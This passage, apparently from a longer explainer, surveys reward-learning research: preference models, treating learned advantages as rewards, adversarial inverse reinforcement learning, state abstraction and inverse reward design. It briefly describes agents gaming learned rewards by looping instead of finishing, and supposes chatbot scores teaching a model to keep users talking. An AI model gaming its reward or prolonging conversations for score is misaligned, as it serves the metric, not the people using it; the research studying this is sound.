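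The researchers tested both models with a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. People recruited online learned the rules, played a few rounds and compared pairs of clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The decision model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the outcome model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the answers people chose probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

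The study shows that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but not whether they judge the vans' moves or compare how much the vans' prospects improved. Nothing in this game happened by chance, so the advantages in a clip add up to the rewards collected plus the change in value between the first square and the last, and both methods give the same answers. Telling them apart would take a game with luck in it, where a bad decision can turn out well.

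### Learning from each kind of preference

Knox and colleagues also used the preferences to learn rewards, then trained a van on each learned reward. With about 180 preferences or more, the van drove nearly perfectly under both models. With fewer, it succeeded more often under the decision model. They also tested the learned rewards on 100 other grids with different layouts but the same true reward. There, the two models performed similarly with some amounts of data, and the decision model did better with others. With roughly 90 or 360 preferences, the outcome model fell short about twice as often.

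So a score learned from judgments of decisions can be used in more than one environment. The decision model is based on the assumption that people compare advantages, and fitting it means finding the underlying reward that would produce them. This reward can be used on a new grid, where the advantages are different.

The outcome model has another weakness in tasks that can end at different times. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the constant can't be inferred from people's choices. But the constant can reverse the task. If a van loses 1 point per step, its best strategy is to reach its destination quickly, but if it gains 1 point per step, its best strategy is never to arrive. The researchers addressed this by including clips that continue after the task has ended and fixing the reward there at 0. When they left those clips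 out of the human data, the outcome model's van scored −12.7 and the decision model's van scored 0.999, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is perfect.

Gambles also cause trouble for outcome comparisons. In another set of simulated grids, a risky square gave a reward of 1,000 or -50 with equal chance, and a safe square gave 50. Simulated annotators who compared outcomes never produced a good policy in ten attempts, while those who compared decisions always did. Anyone who compares outcomes will prefer 1,000 to 50, and 50 to -50. These preferences rank the outcomes but don't show how far apart they are, which determines whether the gamble is worth taking.

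### Treating an advantage as a reward

If people judge decisions but the algorithm assumes that they compare outcomes, it learns an estimate of the advantages and treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this mistake does no harm if the estimate is exact and the environment stays the same. The best move in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximizes its total score makes the best moves. It also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because the advantages are a thorough form of reward shaping.

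Errors in the estimate can do harm even in the original environment. Suppose the learned scores in the corridor are all 0.2 too high. In each cell, "right" still beats "left" by the same margin, so an agent that presses the higher-scoring button reaches the goal. An agent that treats the scores as rewards adds them up over time. From cell 3, it can enter cell 4 and collect 0.2, or turn back and wander forever. Wandering earns the extra 0.2 on every move, which totals 2 after discounting, while the true advantages of those moves total −1. The agent gets 1 for wandering and only 0.2 for finishing.

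If the scores are too low, the agent instead rushes to finish. This is harmless in the corridor but would be harmful in a task where the agent should keep going.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated annotators who judged decisions. They compared agents that treated the learned scores as rewards with agents that always took the highest-scoring move. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched the theory's prediction. An agent that could gain points by looping avoided finishing, and one that lost points on every loop hurried to finish. In the other two runs, both agents did nearly as well as possible. Clips that continue past the task's end again helped, because they pushed the best score in each state towards 0.

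This may explain why training chatbots on preferences works as well as it does. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT usually treated each reply as a separate decision, so the model only had to learn which reply scored highest, and it made no difference whether the score was a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, because scores that were slightly too high could teach the model to keep the user talking. The researchers warn against the usual assumption because it often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task.

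### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A designer can also infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations of the task, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Its advantage over copying the expert is that the reward can be reused in a new environment, where the expert's moves may no longer work.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. An expert who always presses "right" in the corridor may want to reach cell 4, or may be avoiding a penalty for pressing "left". Both explanations fit until someone swaps the controls, because only an expert who wants to reach cell 4 would then switch to pressing "left".

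Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to recover the more useful explanation of an expert's behavior. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from an agent's, while the agent learns to make moves that the classifier classifies as the expert's. The classifier's score serves as the agent's reward. If this score can depend on both states and actions without restriction, it becomes the expert's advantage, which the paper calls a "heavily entangled" reward because it depends on the environment as well as the goal.

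To separate the two, the researchers split the score into a reward g and a shaping term h:

score = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g can depend only on the current state. During training, h absorbs whatever the score owes to the original environment, and the designer keeps only g for the new one. The researchers prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, moves have predictable results, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. (By the arithmetic of the previous section, even the constant can matter when a task can end early.)

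They tested this with two simulated changes. In a maze, they moved a wall so that the agent had to go round it on the other side. They also trained a four-legged robot, the "ant", to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. These are average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| A policy copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
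| A learned reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| A learned reward for states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| The true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, an agent trained with the reward that scored only states did almost as well as one trained with the true reward. An agent trained with the reward that scored both states and actions kept trying to follow the old path into the wall. The ant trained with the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl on its two good legs, which the expert had never shown. Its score was still less than half of what it got with the true reward.

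Restricting the reward to states can lower performance. On a standard running task where nothing changed, the restricted method scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. The true reward there presumably depended partly on the agent's actions, for example through a penalty for wasted effort, and a reward based only on states cannot express that.

Fu and colleagues also state that a reward can work under every possible change in the environment only if it depends on the state alone. This seems too strong, because the theorem by Ng and colleagues also allows a shaping bonus, as long as the bonus uses the state the agent actually enters. The practical advice still holds, since it is hard to tell from demonstrations in one environment whether a learned score depends on the move or on where the move led.

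*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a recovered reward transfers better when one learning algorithm is used to recover it and another to train the agent in the new environment. The first algorithm learns only from the agent's current behaviour, which makes the recovered reward more stable.

### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

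Watching the expert in more than one environment can also rule out the wrong reward. If someone swaps the controls in the corridor and the expert switches to pressing "left", a penalty for pressing "left" no longer explains her behaviour, but a reward for reaching cell 4 explains it both before and after the swap.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Earlier theory had shown that two environments can be enough to infer a transferable reward if they differ in the right way.

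Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the corridor, it would ask for a demonstration with the swapped controls once demonstrations with the ordinary ones revealed nothing new. The method produced equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The researchers also prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available.

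The proof assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows. If those features leave something out, no choice of environment can recover it. An unfamiliar environment may also depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and the guarantee for new environments includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

New goals make transfer harder still. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, observe that learned rewards are unreliable when an agent meets a combination of goal and environment it has not seen before. They train one network to represent how the environment works and another to represent the goal, and encourage each to leave out what the other covers. On simulated control and robotics tasks, the method transferred to new combinations better than earlier methods, given limited guidance in the new setting. The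 eye system at Moorfields similarly separated the part that depends on the scanner from the part that depends on the hospital's rules.

### Grouping states by what to do in them

The label "refer" groups patients who need the same response. Reinforcement learning has an exact theory of when such groupings are safe. An agent that treats similar states as one has less to learn, but it may lose a distinction it needs.

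Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged five kinds of grouping from the finest to the coarsest. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) The right-hand column refers to Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error:

| States can share a group if they have the same | Will Q-learning find the best policy? |
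|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each group, for every action | Yes |
| Action values, for any policy that treats grouped states alike | Yes |
| Action values under the best policy | Yes |
| Best action, with the same value | Yes, if the agent's way of exploring stays fixed |
| Best action | Not always |

The last row may seem surprising, because it might seem that an agent needs to know nothing else if every state in a group calls for the same action.

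Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a room with a button that gives a reward of 10. The right door leads to a room with a button that gives a reward of 1, and there is a coin worth 1 on the way. The best action in both rooms is to press the button, so a designer groups them as "button room". Without discounting, the total reward is 10 for going left and 2 for going right, so the robot should go left.

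A robot that already has the right policy can follow it with this grouping, because "go left, then press the button" never requires it to tell the rooms apart. But a robot that has to learn the policy keeps only one estimate of what a button room is worth. If it has visited both rooms equally often, that estimate is 5.5, so going left appears to be worth 5.5 and going right, with the coin, 6.5. More practice won't correct this, because the estimate is always the same for both doors and the coin always makes going right look better.

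The grouping one row up in the table prevents the mistake because it puts rooms in separate groups when their best actions have different values. A clinic would have the same problem if it used "refer" to decide which patients to call first, since the label covers both moderate and proliferative eye disease.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* considers reusing groupings of states in new tasks, and measures the benefit by how much faster an agent finds the best policy. Grouping states by their best action is risky for this purpose because a new task may have different best actions.

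### A written reward as evidence

A reward for outcomes can still reward the wrong outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that what designers want is too complex to write down exactly, so agents have to work from an approximation. The approximation may be good enough in the situations the designers had in mind but fail in others.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass. If the robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, it may drive straight through if it follows the reward as written.

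The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true reward that the resulting behaviour earns there)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then infers which goals could have led Alice to write her reward. Alice's test environment had no lava, so a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as no penalty. The robot concludes that her reward is no evidence either way about lava. It remains confident about grass, because changing the reward for grass would have changed the behaviour Alice saw.

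Similarly, in the corridor, a designer might penalize pressing "left". An agent that reasons backwards treats this penalty as possible evidence of the outcome she wants, and notices that a reward for reaching cell 4 would have led to the same behaviour. When the controls change and the two rewards would lead to different behaviour, the agent can stop and ask which one she meant.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still drive through it. Suppose it assigns equal probability to rewards of +5, 0 and −5. The average is 0, so a robot that plans by averages will ignore its uncertainty and drive through. The researchers therefore had it plan for the worst of the possible rewards, which makes it go around the lava. In their simulations, robots that did this entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

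The method also helped when a reward relied on a misleading cue. In one test, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, and Alice's reward happened to use one of them. Later, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target, while the other's matched grass. The robot had no way to determine which sensor she had meant to use, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

A harder test shows how state labels can undermine the method. The robot was given 50 measurements of each square instead of a sensor reading that stood for lava. When Alice's reward was a formula applied directly to those measurements, the robot could still tell that lava was unlike anything she had considered. In another version, a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, and her reward used only these classes. All the robots did worse, including those that reasoned about her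 goals, because the classifier had no class for lava and sometimes labeled it a target, which hid the evidence that it was unfamiliar.

Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will use its uncertainty better by asking the designer further questions. Their experiments used simple grids and rewards that were weighted sums of features. They also assumed that designers make mistakes at random, although a real designer may repeat the same kind of mistake.

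*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, instead of one formula that works everywhere. This gives the robot more evidence, and it looks for a goal that would explain all of the rewards. As with demonstrations, a second environment helps only if it differs in a way that matters. If none of the environments contains lava, the robot will still have to ask about lava.
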